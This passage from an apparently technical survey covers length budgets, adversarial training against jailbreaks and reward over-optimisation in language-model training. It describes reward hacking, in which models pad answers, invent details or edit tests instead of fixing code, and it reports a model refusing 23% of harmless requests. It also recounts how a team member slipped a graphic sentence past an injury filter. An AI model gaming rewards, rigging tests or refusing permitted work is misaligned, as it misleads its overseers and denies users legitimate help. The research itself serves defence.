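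Most of the gain in accuracy probably comes from reinforcement learning in general. The paper has no run on the same data without a length budget, but DeepScaleR-1.5B is a rough substitute, since it is the same starting model trained on the larger dataset that PALU's problems came from. In the LACONIC tests, it scored 4.4 points above the starting model over four benchmarks and used 5,176 tokens instead of 9,940. PALU gained 4.7 points on the same benchmarks and used about 3,600 tokens. So the length budget may have contributed about a quarter of the shortening and little of the accuracy gain.

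Budgets for individual questions also adapt better than a global target. In a smaller experiment with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues compared PALU with two methods that aimed for 8,000 tokens. On science questions, the smallest model's answers already averaged about 6,500 tokens, so that target left almost nothing to shorten. PALU shortened answers in mathematics, logic and science at all three sizes.

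### Methods without a multiplier

L1 trains a model to follow a length stated in the prompt. The L1-Exact version aims for that length, while L1-Max treats it as a maximum. A single model can then handle many budgets, whereas LACONIC needs a new training run for each. ThinkPrune cuts answers off during training and lowers the cutoff in stages. An answer that doesn't finish before the cutoff earns nothing, and the reward has no length term. DLER also relies on truncation. Other methods subtract a penalty that grows with length according to a fixed rule.

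On DeepScaleR-1.5B, LACONIC reached 50.3% accuracy with 2,462 tokens, ThinkPrune 49.7% with 2,819, and L1-Max 45.4% with 2,231. These runs share a starting model but differ in answer length, which may account for part of each gap in accuracy. Lengths were closer on Qwen3-8B, where LACONIC scored 52.2% with 1,096 tokens and L1-Max 51.6% with 1,192, but a gap that small could easily reverse in another run. The comparisons of LACONIC with plain GRPO and with fixed weights are more reliable, because only the treatment of length changed. PALU's comparison with 12 other methods is the least controlled, because the paper doesn't match their lengths or describe how each one was trained.

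In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner comparison, though on agents that act over many turns instead of models that write one answer. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks in simulated apps and a grid world. They limited tokens, app calls or turns, and showed the model its remaining budget at every turn. All the methods used the same prompts, budgets and random seed, with a variant of GRPO that doesn't average over each answer's tokens.

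The table shows seven of the ten budget rules. The last column is the average gap between a rule and the best rule at each budget, in percentage points of tasks completed within budget.

| Rule | Reward for a successful run that exceeds its budget | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, as in DLER | None, because the run stops at the budget | 7.6 |
| No reward over budget | 0 | 3.3 |
| Fixed punishment over budget | −1 | 6.0 |
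| Linear penalty above the budget | Falls from 1 to 0.5 at twice the budget | 14.0 |
| Linear penalty from the start | Falls from 0.5 to 0 at twice the budget | 3.8 |
| Learned multiplier | 1 minus the multiplier, never below 0 | 7.5 |
| Learned multiplier plus linear penalty | 1 minus up to 0.5 for each | 2.9 |

The multiplier alone did no better than truncation. Combined with a linear penalty, it had the smallest gap, but it was only 0.4 points ahead of the simple rule of giving no reward to answers that exceed the budget, and most comparisons used a single seed. A team that trains agents could reasonably start with the simple rule.

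The linear penalty above the budget probably did worst because a run that succeeds after using twice its budget still earns half the reward. Truncation did worse than the no-reward rule, even though both reward only success within the budget. Lamb and colleagues suggest this is because runs continue past the budget under the no-reward rule, so training can discourage the extra actions, while truncation removes those actions from the data. Truncation does save the compute needed to generate them.

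### Where length budgets fail

A model can meet its budget by leaving hard problems unsolved. With LACONIC's strictest budget, accuracy fell by 2 points on MATH and by almost 11 on AIME. Part of the AIME loss comes from the 4,000-token cutoff in training, since GRPO with the same cutoff and no budget lost 9 points. The cutoff prevents the model from learning to finish longer solutions.

The penalty can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues cap λ so that a long correct answer always receives more reward than a short wrong one. But a long attempt may fail, and the penalty applies either way. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time with 4,000 tokens and 10% of the time with 1,500. With a budget of 1,500 and λ = 0.3, the penalty for the long attempt is 0.3 × 2,500/1,500 = 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The short attempt has an expected reward of 0.1, so training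 favours it. Easy problems dominate most averages, so a team can detect this effect by reporting accuracy separately for easy and hard problems.

Models can also lose accuracy outside the training domain. Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on general knowledge, science and legal reasoning. LACONIC averaged 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO without a budget, and used 44% fewer tokens. L1-Exact fell to 28.3%. LACONIC's small loss is weak evidence that it preserves accuracy, because all the models scored close to guessing on two of the three tests, which are multiple-choice exams, and so had little accuracy to lose. The results also omit the original model. Gao and colleagues do not claim that PALU generalises to other domains, and its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 24.2% even on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems. The agents generalised better. Those that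 had learned under turn budgets still adjusted to their budgets on a new set of personal-assistant tasks without retraining.

A limit on the mean can also allow very long answers. If nine answers have 900 tokens each and a tenth has 11,000, the mean is 1,910, which meets a budget of 2,000. LACONIC would penalise the long answer, but because the mean is below the budget, λ would fall towards zero and the penalty would shrink with it. Budgets of different sizes create a similar problem, because a model can exceed the tight ones and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. Lamb and colleagues therefore give each budget its own multiplier and limit the share of runs that exceed it.

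None of their rules achieved full compliance at every budget. The fixed punishment generally came closest, but the model completed somewhat fewer tasks under it. A service with a strict limit therefore still needs a cutoff when the model is in use, and users whose answers are cut off may get no result at all. For such a service, it is more useful to constrain the share of answers over the limit than the mean length.

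## Training for robustness to adversarial prompts

The limits so far apply to prompts drawn from a dataset, but an attacker chooses the prompt, so robustness requires a limit on worst-case harm. A model that responds harmfully to only one phrasing in a million meets almost any limit on average harm, but anyone who finds that phrasing can use it repeatedly.

For a request x, let A(x) be the set of prompts into which an attacker could turn it, for example by rewording it or adding text. The constraint is then

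max over x′ in A(x) of E[c(x′, y)] ≤ b,

where y is the model's answer to x′. The maximum is at most b exactly when every prompt in A(x) has a mean cost of at most b, so this line contains one constraint for each of those prompts. If the attacker can add just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 10⁹⁰ of them. If the added text can have any length, or the attacker changes something continuous such as the brightness of a pixel, the number is infinite. The pointwise constraints of Hounie and colleagues, by comparison, cover about 12,000 unsafe training prompts.

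### An inner search and an outer update

There are too many of these prompts to store a multiplier for each, but by complementary slackness nearly all the multipliers would be zero at the solution. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 10%, and three phrasings of a request get harmful answers 2%, 5% and 30% of the time. Only the third needs a penalty at first. But while training brings its rate down to 10%, another phrasing may rise above the limit, so developers have to search again for phrasings that exceed it.

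Adversarial training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the model fixed and searches for the input on which it performs worst. The outer step trains the model to respond well to that input, and the next search attacks the updated model.

Adversarial training only approximates the constrained problem. It normally minimizes the worst-case loss without setting a threshold b. The inner search can also miss the worst input, so although it can show that a model violates a limit, it can't prove that the model meets it.

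### Semi-infinite constrained learning

The formal link between adversarial training and constraints comes from work on image classifiers. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, pose the problem

minimise E[ max over δ of ℓ(x + δ) ], subject to E[ℓ(x)] ≤ ρ.

Here ℓ(x) is the classifier's loss on image x, and δ is a change too small to alter what the image shows. Training minimizes the worst-case loss over δ, subject to a constraint that protects performance on unaltered images.

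They remove the inner maximum by giving each image x a number t(x) and minimising the average of t, subject to ℓ(x + δ) ≤ t(x) for every allowed perturbation δ. This adds one unknown and infinitely many constraints per image, which makes the problem semi-infinite.

The multipliers on these constraints form a probability distribution over the changes δ. Under mild assumptions, the best distribution is proportional to max(0, ℓ(x + δ) − μ), where μ is a cutoff. In a simplified example, four possible changes have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.6. With μ = 0, their probabilities are 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.65. With μ = 0.6, the first two have probability 0 and the others have 0.09 and 0.91. As μ approaches 2.6, only the worst change remains. Training can therefore sample changes in proportion to how far their loss exceeds μ, without having to find the worst one.

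Their algorithm, DALE (dual adversarial learning), uses μ = 0. It adjusts the change to each image to raise the loss, adding some random noise, and updates the classifier on both the altered and the original images. It then updates the multiplier on the original images' loss. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

| Training | Original images | Attacked images |
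|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES, a method with a fixed penalty | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, weight fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, weight fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

In every row, greater robustness comes with lower accuracy, and ρ controls how much accuracy is lost. Robey and colleagues conclude that DALE's robustness depends on adapting the multiplier. The evidence is weak, because a fixed weight of 0.1 beats the adaptive run with ρ = 0.5 on both measures. Robustness also improved as the fixed weight fell, and 0.1 was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have matched the best adaptive run.

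The constraint has a clearer advantage in theory. Robey and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough network and enough data, the training problem has a solution that also nearly meets the limit on new images. Standard theory for a fixed penalty covers only the weighted total, so accuracy on original images could be worse than expected while robustness is better than expected.

The method doesn't carry over directly to text. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change to every pixel, but no simple distance separates rewordings that keep a request harmful from those that don't. Text also changes in whole tokens, so an algorithm can't move a prompt slightly towards higher loss. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers semi-infinite learning in its part on altered images. Its defence for language models, SmoothLLM, instead runs the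 model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results.

### A filter for injurious story completions

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at adversarial training with language models. A model with 2.7 billion parameters reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. A second, smaller model serves as a filter, and only this model is trained adversarially. It estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury, and if that probability is above a threshold, the first model has to try again.

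The team began with about 166,000 labelled examples and attacked the filter in three rounds. Contractors produced 1,492 training examples by hand, a language model produced 12,514 by paraphrasing, and contractors using a rewriting tool produced 4,904. Each round's examples replaced an equal number of ordinary ones, so a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original filter and 26 minutes in the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes for the final filter.

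The constraint lies in the choice of threshold. Contractors compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones, where a preference rate of 50% means that filtering costs no quality. Ziegler and colleagues then solved

minimise τ, subject to Q(τ) > 48%,

where τ is the threshold and Q(τ) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate. In other words, they used the strictest filter that kept quality above a floor. They chose this single number after training, so they could simply compare candidate values, and no multiplier was necessary. Using the lower end of the interval also makes the choice more cautious when the quality data is noisy.

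At the chosen thresholds, the filter rejected any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of injury. As a result, it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly matters for stories, because the first model can write another sentence and most scenes can continue without an injury. But a specific question may not have a second answer as good as the first, so a threshold this strict could reduce quality much more in other tasks.

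In a test on 100,033 ordinary examples, the final filter missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. Roughly 1 in 37,000 of the examples it accepted was injurious, compared with 1 in 41 before filtering. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%.

However, the original filter had also missed 2 of the 2,447, at almost the same threshold and quality. The low miss rate on ordinary text therefore came from the strict threshold and the initial training. The adversarial rounds only made it harder to find failures by deliberately searching for them.

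Even that gain may be smaller than it looks. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood Research, which ran the project, concluded that the filter was not robust and that its own first announcement had been too positive. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a team member wrote a sentence describing a sudden, graphic death that passed the filter with an estimated 0.10% chance of injury. The instructions had rewarded contractors for getting the lowest possible score on a sentence that still counted as injurious, so most of their examples were borderline and the filter was trained on few blatant ones.

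Redwood Research also suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognise the style of the tool-assisted examples, which would lengthen the search without making the filter safer on other text. The team had updated the filter only once while collecting those examples, and more frequent updates would have forced contractors to abandon tricks that no longer worked. The filter was probably also too small. At a threshold of 50%, it passed over 99% of the tool-assisted validation examples, although most were injurious.

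### A fixed weight on usefulness

Later defences train the language model itself to refuse. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, use the standard objective,

minimise α · L_adv + (1 − α) · L_utility.

L_adv is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests after an inner search has added adversarial text to the requests. L_utility is the loss on ordinary instructions and answers. The objective is a weighted sum of the two, as it is when safety examples are mixed into new training data, except that here the harmful prompts keep changing to match the model's current weaknesses. Because the weight α is fixed, the objective does not enforce a minimum level of usefulness or a maximum level of harm.

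The only explicit limit is on how many tokens the attacker can add. Searching for long additions takes a lot of memory and time, so Fu and colleagues asked how short the training attacks can be and still protect against longer ones. Their theory suggests that the necessary length grows with the square root of the length used in a real attack. If attackers make their additions four times as long, the training attacks only need to be twice as long. The proof concerns a much simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems, so it makes the rule plausible for language models but doesn't establish it.

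In experiments on five open models, training on attacks with 20 added tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 added tokens by at least 30%. That is encouraging given how short the training attacks were, but it doesn't put a limit on harm, because an attack that had worked 90% of the time could still work 63% of the time after a 30% reduction.

### Adversarial training on internal activations

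In latent adversarial training, the inner search changes the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, instead of the input text. The outer update then trains the model to behave well despite these changes. Activations are continuous, so the search can follow gradients, as it does with images.

The search must keep the size of the change, ‖δ‖, at or below ε. Projection enforces this limit exactly, without a multiplier. If a step produces a change of size 5 and ε is 2, the algorithm scales the change by 0.4. However, the limit restricts the simulated attacker, not the model's harmfulness. It is also hard to interpret, because some changes within the limit may correspond to no prompt that anyone could write, and some real prompts may move the activations further than ε.

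In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) target the parts of the activations that differ most consistently between harmful and harmless requests. During training, they weaken this signal on harmful requests and teach the model to refuse anyway. The loss is another fixed weighted sum, with separate weights for refusals and general text.

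This training can make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, so Yi and colleagues correct for this when the model is in use. A linear classifier estimates the probability P that a request is one of these. If P is above a small threshold P₀, the method shifts the model's activations by the smallest amount that lowers P to P₀. This constrained problem has an exact solution, but the constraint is on the classifier's estimate and applies only after training. The classifier learns only to separate harmless requests that sound dangerous from plainly harmless ones, so a harmful request might trigger the same shift, making the model more likely to answer it. In tests with five types of attack, Yi and colleagues report a better balance of safety and usefulness than existing defences.

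Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, do use a learned multiplier, in a method called latent adversarial paraphrasing (LAP). Its aim is to make the model answer equally well however a user phrases an ordinary question, so it isn't a defence against attacks. The inner search solves

maximise ‖δ‖, subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε,

where J(δ) is the model's loss on the correct answer when its activations change by δ. The idea is that a paraphrase can move the activations a long way but shouldn't make the correct answer much less likely. Projection can't enforce this limit, because the loss depends on δ through all the remaining layers, so the method updates log λ much as Safe RLHF does. The outer update then minimises the ordinary training loss with δ in place.

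It's unclear how well the multiplier kept the size of the change within its limit. Fu and Barez tried limits of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and the size of the change grew steadily at all three. At 0.01 the multiplier kept rising, which suggests that the search often ended with the change still above the limit.

The test of LAP used 100 questions, each with ten paraphrases, and measured how often the model's answer beat GPT-4's on the least successful paraphrase. For Llama-3-8B, this win rate was 1.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.0% with LAP. In a separate experiment that tested parts of the method, the same model scored 5.0% with LAP and 1.6% with the multiplier fixed at zero. The unexplained 3-point gap between the two LAP scores is larger than the 0.6-point improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, so the benefit is uncertain.

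In the same experiments, standard latent adversarial training reduced general ability, lowering Llama-3-8B's average over six benchmarks from 59.9 to 57.0. Nearly all of the loss came from one set of science questions, on which accuracy fell from 80.3% to 62.8%. A model could meet a floor on average usefulness despite a failure like this, so a team should set separate floors for the abilities it cares about most.

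### Safety limits during generation

*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) presents SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that enforces explicit safety limits without fine-tuning the model. SaP uses examples labelled safe or unsafe to learn several linear limits on features of the model's activations. Together, these limits enclose a safe region. If the activations leave this region while the model is generating text, SaP searches for the smallest change that brings them back, using a few steps of a Lagrangian method. Otherwise, it leaves the text unchanged.

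In tests with nine attack methods on three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, SaP preserved accuracy on a broad knowledge test and had a much lower attack success rate than most of the other defences. But its learned boundary classified only 84% to 91% of test examples correctly, depending on the model. Activations can therefore satisfy every limit while the answer is harmful, just as a learned cost model can rate a harmful answer as safe. The training data also included examples from the three attack methods that worked best on each model, so the test was easier than one with entirely new attacks.

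### How much of this is constrained optimisation?

The next table separates the explicit limits from the quantities that each method only minimises or weights.

| Method | What has a limit | What is minimised or weighted | How the limit is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALE (images) | Loss on original images | Loss on altered images | Learned multiplier |
| Story filter | Quality of the text (floor) | Filter threshold | Comparison of candidate thresholds |
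| Adversarial training on prompts | Length of the added text | Safety and usefulness, with fixed weights | Fixed number of tokens in the search |
| Latent adversarial training | Size of the change to activations | Loss under that change | Projection |
| Yi and colleagues | Classifier's estimate, after training | Safety and general losses, with fixed weights | Exact shift of the activations |
| LAP | Rise in loss caused by the change | Ordinary training loss | Learned multiplier in the inner search |
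| SaP (no fine-tuning) | Learned safety scores | Size of the correction | A few Lagrangian steps |

None of these methods enforces the limit on worst-case harm described at the start of this section, because checking that limit requires the true worst prompt and a search finds only the worst prompt it reaches. DALE and the story filter instead limit the loss of usefulness, which a team can measure on ordinary data. Of the two, only the story filter involves a language model, and its constraint sets one number after training. On this evidence, adversarial training of language models is mainly optimisation with fixed weights, and most of its constraints restrict the simulated attacker.

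A team could fairly easily bring adversarial training closer to constrained fine-tuning by keeping the adversarial loss as the objective, requiring L_utility ≤ ρ, and replacing the fixed weight α with a learned multiplier, as DALE does for images. None of the language-model experiments described here include this change. The model's robustness would still depend on how well the inner search finds attacks.

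## Stopping optimisation before the reward is gamed

Adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning can accidentally run a similar search for answers that the reward model overrates, because it reinforces whatever scores highly. The result is reward hacking, in which a model might pad its answers, invent details to sound expert, or edit a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

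Reward gaming can be measured as over-optimisation, in which true quality usually improves at first as training raises a proxy reward, then peaks and declines. Tracking true quality with human ratings is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model. This model labelled the data for training proxy reward models, then scored the answers of policies trained against those proxies. Past a certain point, the gold score fell as the proxy reward rose, and simple formulas fitted the curves well. Larger proxies and more training data reduced over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that the set-up can't capture errors in the gold labels themselves, such as a rater choosing an answer that only looks right.

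*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent example. After PPO training, the model's proxy score was 1.86 points above its gold score of 3.52. In a separate test for excessive caution, a model trained in the same way refused 23% of harmless requests.

Another small example shows how the decline happens. A model can answer a question vaguely, answer it correctly, or confidently make up an answer. The reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers, so it scores these 1, 2 and 3, but their true quality is 0, 1 and −1. The table shows the policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence.

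| KL weight β | Vague | Correct | Invented | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69% | 30% | 1% | 1.32 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 5% | 1.61 | 0.47 |
| 0.63 | 29% | 61% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 1.96 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 1% | 35% | 64% | 2.62 | −0.29 |

At first, training mostly replaces vague answers with correct ones. The invented answer starts out rare but eventually becomes the most common because it scores higher. True quality peaks at a mean proxy reward of 1.81, which is the proxy point.

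### A target for each reward

Developers often combine several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. This makes over-optimisation harder to manage, because each reward can stop being a good guide at a different value. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, find a proxy point for each reward and train the model to reach all of them without going past any. Their most successful version, ξ-PPO, solves

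minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[rᵢ] = θᵢ for every reward i,

where θᵢ is the proxy point of reward i. The usual roles are reversed here, since the rewards are in the constraints and closeness to the reference model is the objective. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the untrained reference model.

The Lagrangian is

−KL(π ‖ π₀) + Σᵢ ξᵢ(E[rᵢ] − θᵢ).

Because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier ξᵢ can be positive or negative. It rises while reward i is below its target and falls while the reward is above it. When the multiplier is negative, training pushes the reward down. A ceiling or a floor alone would need only a non-negative multiplier, which can push the reward in just one direction.

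With a single reward, the method is ordinary RLHF with an automatically chosen KL weight. In the example, requiring a mean proxy reward of 1.81 gives the policy in the β = 0.63 row. With several rewards, the method also has to find their relative weights.

In practice, Moskovitz and colleagues pass each multiplier through the tanh function, which keeps its effect between −1 and 1. With N rewards, the policy's advantage is

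(N − Σᵢ tanh ξᵢ) · A₀ + Σᵢ tanh ξᵢ · Aᵢ,

where A₀ is the advantage for staying close to the reference model and Aᵢ is the advantage for reward i. With two rewards and tanh values of 0.6 and −0.2, closeness gets a weight of 1.6. If both targets are out of reach, both values approach 1 and the weight on closeness approaches zero, so nothing holds the model near its starting point.

The method includes two other changes for stability. The multiplier updates use measured rewards instead of the value function's estimates, which were inaccurate early in training. The updates also use little momentum, so that a multiplier doesn't stay high long after the model has reached its target.

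### Why proxy points shift

Finding each proxy point separately can give the wrong targets, because training on one reward also changes the others. Suppose true quality is 2a − a² + 2b − b², where a and b are two rewards. Quality is then highest at a = b = 1. If training on a alone also raises b by half as much, quality along that path is 3a − 1.25a², which peaks at a = 1.2. Training on b alone would likewise give 1.2 for b, so using both numbers would overshoot both targets. If raising one reward instead lowered the other by half as much, the separate peaks would be at 0.4, which is far too low.

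Moskovitz and colleagues therefore estimate the points together. They record both rewards and true quality throughout several training runs, fit a smooth surface for quality as a function of the two rewards, and use the reward values at its highest point. They ignore regions with few measurements, where the surface could rise without support from the data.

### The dialogue experiment

The experiments used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the next line of an everyday conversation. The training set contained about 35,000 lines from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, a score for how closely the model's wording matches the line a person wrote. The other was an intent score, which is 1 if a classifier assigns the model's line and the human line to the same category, such as question or instruction, and 0 otherwise.

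"True quality" was the average of two groups of automatic measures, three for overlap with the human-written line and three for the variety and length of the text, and no people rated the results. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these measures because over-optimisation occurred for both rewards, and say they weren't trying to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether constraints keep a model near a known peak, but it is weak evidence that the resulting conversations are better.

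The fitted surface peaked at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23. These values served as the targets in a comparison of several objectives, each run with five random seeds.

| Method | Objective | Limit on each reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise squared distances from the proxy points, with fixed weights | None |
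| All-PPO | Maximise a fixed weighted sum of rewards, with a KL limit | At most the proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | At least the proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Minimise KL divergence | Exactly the proxy point |

ξ-PPO and μ-PPO gave the best true quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. μ-PPO kept raising the intent score past its proxy point, which a floor permits. All-PPO stayed below both points but did worse, probably because its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints push them down, which made training unstable.

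The comparison with PPO was reasonably fair. PPO used the best reward weights from ten initial runs, and finding the proxy points also took ten runs. The weights were tuned for one length of training. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, as we would expect of a method that targets a level of reward instead of always trying to increase it.

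With both targets set 10% lower, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. With both set 10% higher, the model over-optimised the rewards and ended up worse. Targets from the joint surface also worked better than targets from separate runs.

### Finding the points during one run

This method requires ten preliminary runs, which take a lot of computation. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore developed a version that searches for the targets during training. It uses the Nelder–Mead algorithm, which needs only measurements of quality, not gradients.

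With two rewards, the search starts with three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. The model trains until it reaches each pair, and the team measures true quality there. The algorithm then replaces the worst corner, usually by trying a point on the opposite side of the triangle. It looks further in the same direction if that point is good and shrinks the triangle if the point is bad. Each new pair becomes the next target for ξ-PPO.

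The starting triangle has to be close to the untrained model's scores. Otherwise the search proposes combinations that no model can reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. Capping each pair at one-eighth of the run keeps the search from spending too long on an unreachable target.

The search took about 20 hours on one GPU and used 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for ten preliminary runs and a final run of 128,000 steps each. The final quality was good, although some searches stopped at a local peak rather than the highest one. The range of reachable targets was small, so the initial triangle might have contained a good pair by luck. With five or ten rewards, the search would be harder and would need more measurements of true quality.

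### What if nobody can measure true quality?

Every version of the method needs some measure of true quality, and a team that has one could simply stop training when quality begins to fall. For a single reward, early stopping is the natural first choice because it needs no multiplier or threshold. It works less well for several rewards, because it ends the optimisation of all of them even if only one has passed its useful range. Constraints can hold that reward in place while the others improve.

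The proxy points would be more valuable if a team could find them once and reuse them. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, with a learned reward model in place of the automatic text scores. Their gold model was based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They trained proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on its labels, then used each proxy to train Alpaca-7B. To set the threshold for ξ-PPO, they ran unconstrained PPO several times and chose the most cautious peak.

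The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold score continued to change. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to detect when over-optimisation begins. In the three-answer example, for instance, a model that answers correctly 81% of the time and vaguely 19% has a mean proxy reward of 1.81 and a true quality of 0.81. A model that invents 41% of its answers and is otherwise vague has nearly the same proxy reward but a true quality of −0.41. Minimising the KL divergence selects one of the many policies with the required mean proxy reward, but a real training run may drift between them.

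They also found the method unstable, a common problem with multipliers. The test used only one reward, so it provides little evidence of how well the method balances several. But it suggests that a proxy point is less reusable than a limit on length, because the same proxy score can correspond to different quality at different stages of training.

Their own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), restricts which answers the model explores. The reward model also learns to predict the next token in its own training data. If the policy chooses a token with almost no probability under this prediction, BSPO gives that choice the lowest possible value. The idea is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. In their experiments, the proxy model agreed with the gold model on an average of 76% of comparisons when the answers contained only familiar tokens,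 but on 58% when they didn't.

BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three proxies, and the proxy and gold scores both kept rising during training. But the gold score again came from a second model rather than from human judgement. BSPO also can't correct a reward model's errors on familiar text, which might arise if the reward model's training data consistently favoured long answers.

### Reward-model ensembles

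A team can also train several reward models and distrust answers that the models score differently. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, developed two ways to combine the scores. One uses the lowest score, and the other subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose four reward models score an answer 3, 3.2, 2.9 and −1. The mean is 2.0, but the first rule uses the lowest score, −1, so one low score is enough to discourage the answer. The second rule subtracts the variance, weighted by 0.5, from the mean and gives 0.5. If all four models overrate the answer and score it about 3, neither rule helps.

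Dai, Chen and colleagues tested both rules with four reward models. Over-optimisation still occurred, which they attribute to the models making the same mistakes on unfamiliar answers. Ensembles need more compute because several models must score every answer, but unlike proxy points, they don't require measurements of true quality during training. They are a reasonable precaution when the reward models differ in training data or architecture, which makes them less likely to share errors.

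### What a KL limit prevents

The most common defence is to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. The standard KL term has a fixed weight, but Moskovitz and colleagues point out that developers often adjust this weight until the divergence reaches a target. The weight then acts as a Lagrange multiplier that enforces a KL limit. For example, if the divergence is 10% above its target, the weight increases by 10% of a chosen step size.

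A KL limit prevents large overall changes to the model, which leaves it less opportunity to exploit the reward. In the confident-invention example, a limit of 0.41 stops training at the peak of true quality, 0.51. But the limit doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. A policy that never invents and answers correctly 74% of the time also has a divergence of 0.41, and its true quality is 0.74. Training moves away from that policy because the proxy reward scores inventions more highly.

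The right limit is therefore hard to know in advance, and it doesn't transfer between training methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. According to a summary of the paper, reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence for the same amount of optimisation. A limit that is safe for one method could be far too loose or too tight for the other.

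In the BSPO experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty over-optimised at small divergences, while BSPO avoided over-optimisation even at larger ones. This fits the idea that over-optimisation depends on whether the reward model can score the policy's outputs reliably, as well as on how far the policy has diverged.

### Correlated proxies and chi-squared divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues developed a theory in 2025 that connects drift to true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r when the reference model is acting, but assume nothing about behaviour that the reference model never shows. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference model. This is a stricter definition than going past the peak. In the example, the β = 0.5 policy is over-optimised but still better than the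 reference, while the β = 0.25 policy has hacked its reward.

Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO, unrelated to the preference-training method of the same name), solves

maximise E[proxy reward] − σ√(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. In standard RLHF, where the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, it reduces to a comparison of answer probabilities. If an answer's probability is p under the new policy and q under the reference model, the answer contributes (p − q)²/q.

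Chi-squared divergence penalises increases in the probability of rare answers much more heavily than KL divergence does. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 10% adds 0.23 to the KL sum and 0.81 to the chi-squared divergence. Raising it from 0.01% to 10% adds 0.69 and about 100, respectively. A large penalty on these increases makes sense because the correlation gives the least information about rare answers.

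### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this theory. ORPO trains against one proxy, but many different true rewards could have the same correlation with it. They therefore maximise the lowest true reward that any of these candidates would give:

maximise over π, minimise over R, of E[R],

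where R can be any reward with correlation r to the proxy and a fixed mean and standard deviation under the reference model.

The inner minimum has an exact formula. Put both rewards on a scale where the reference model has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let a be the new policy's mean proxy reward. The true reward then improves by at least

r·a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²).

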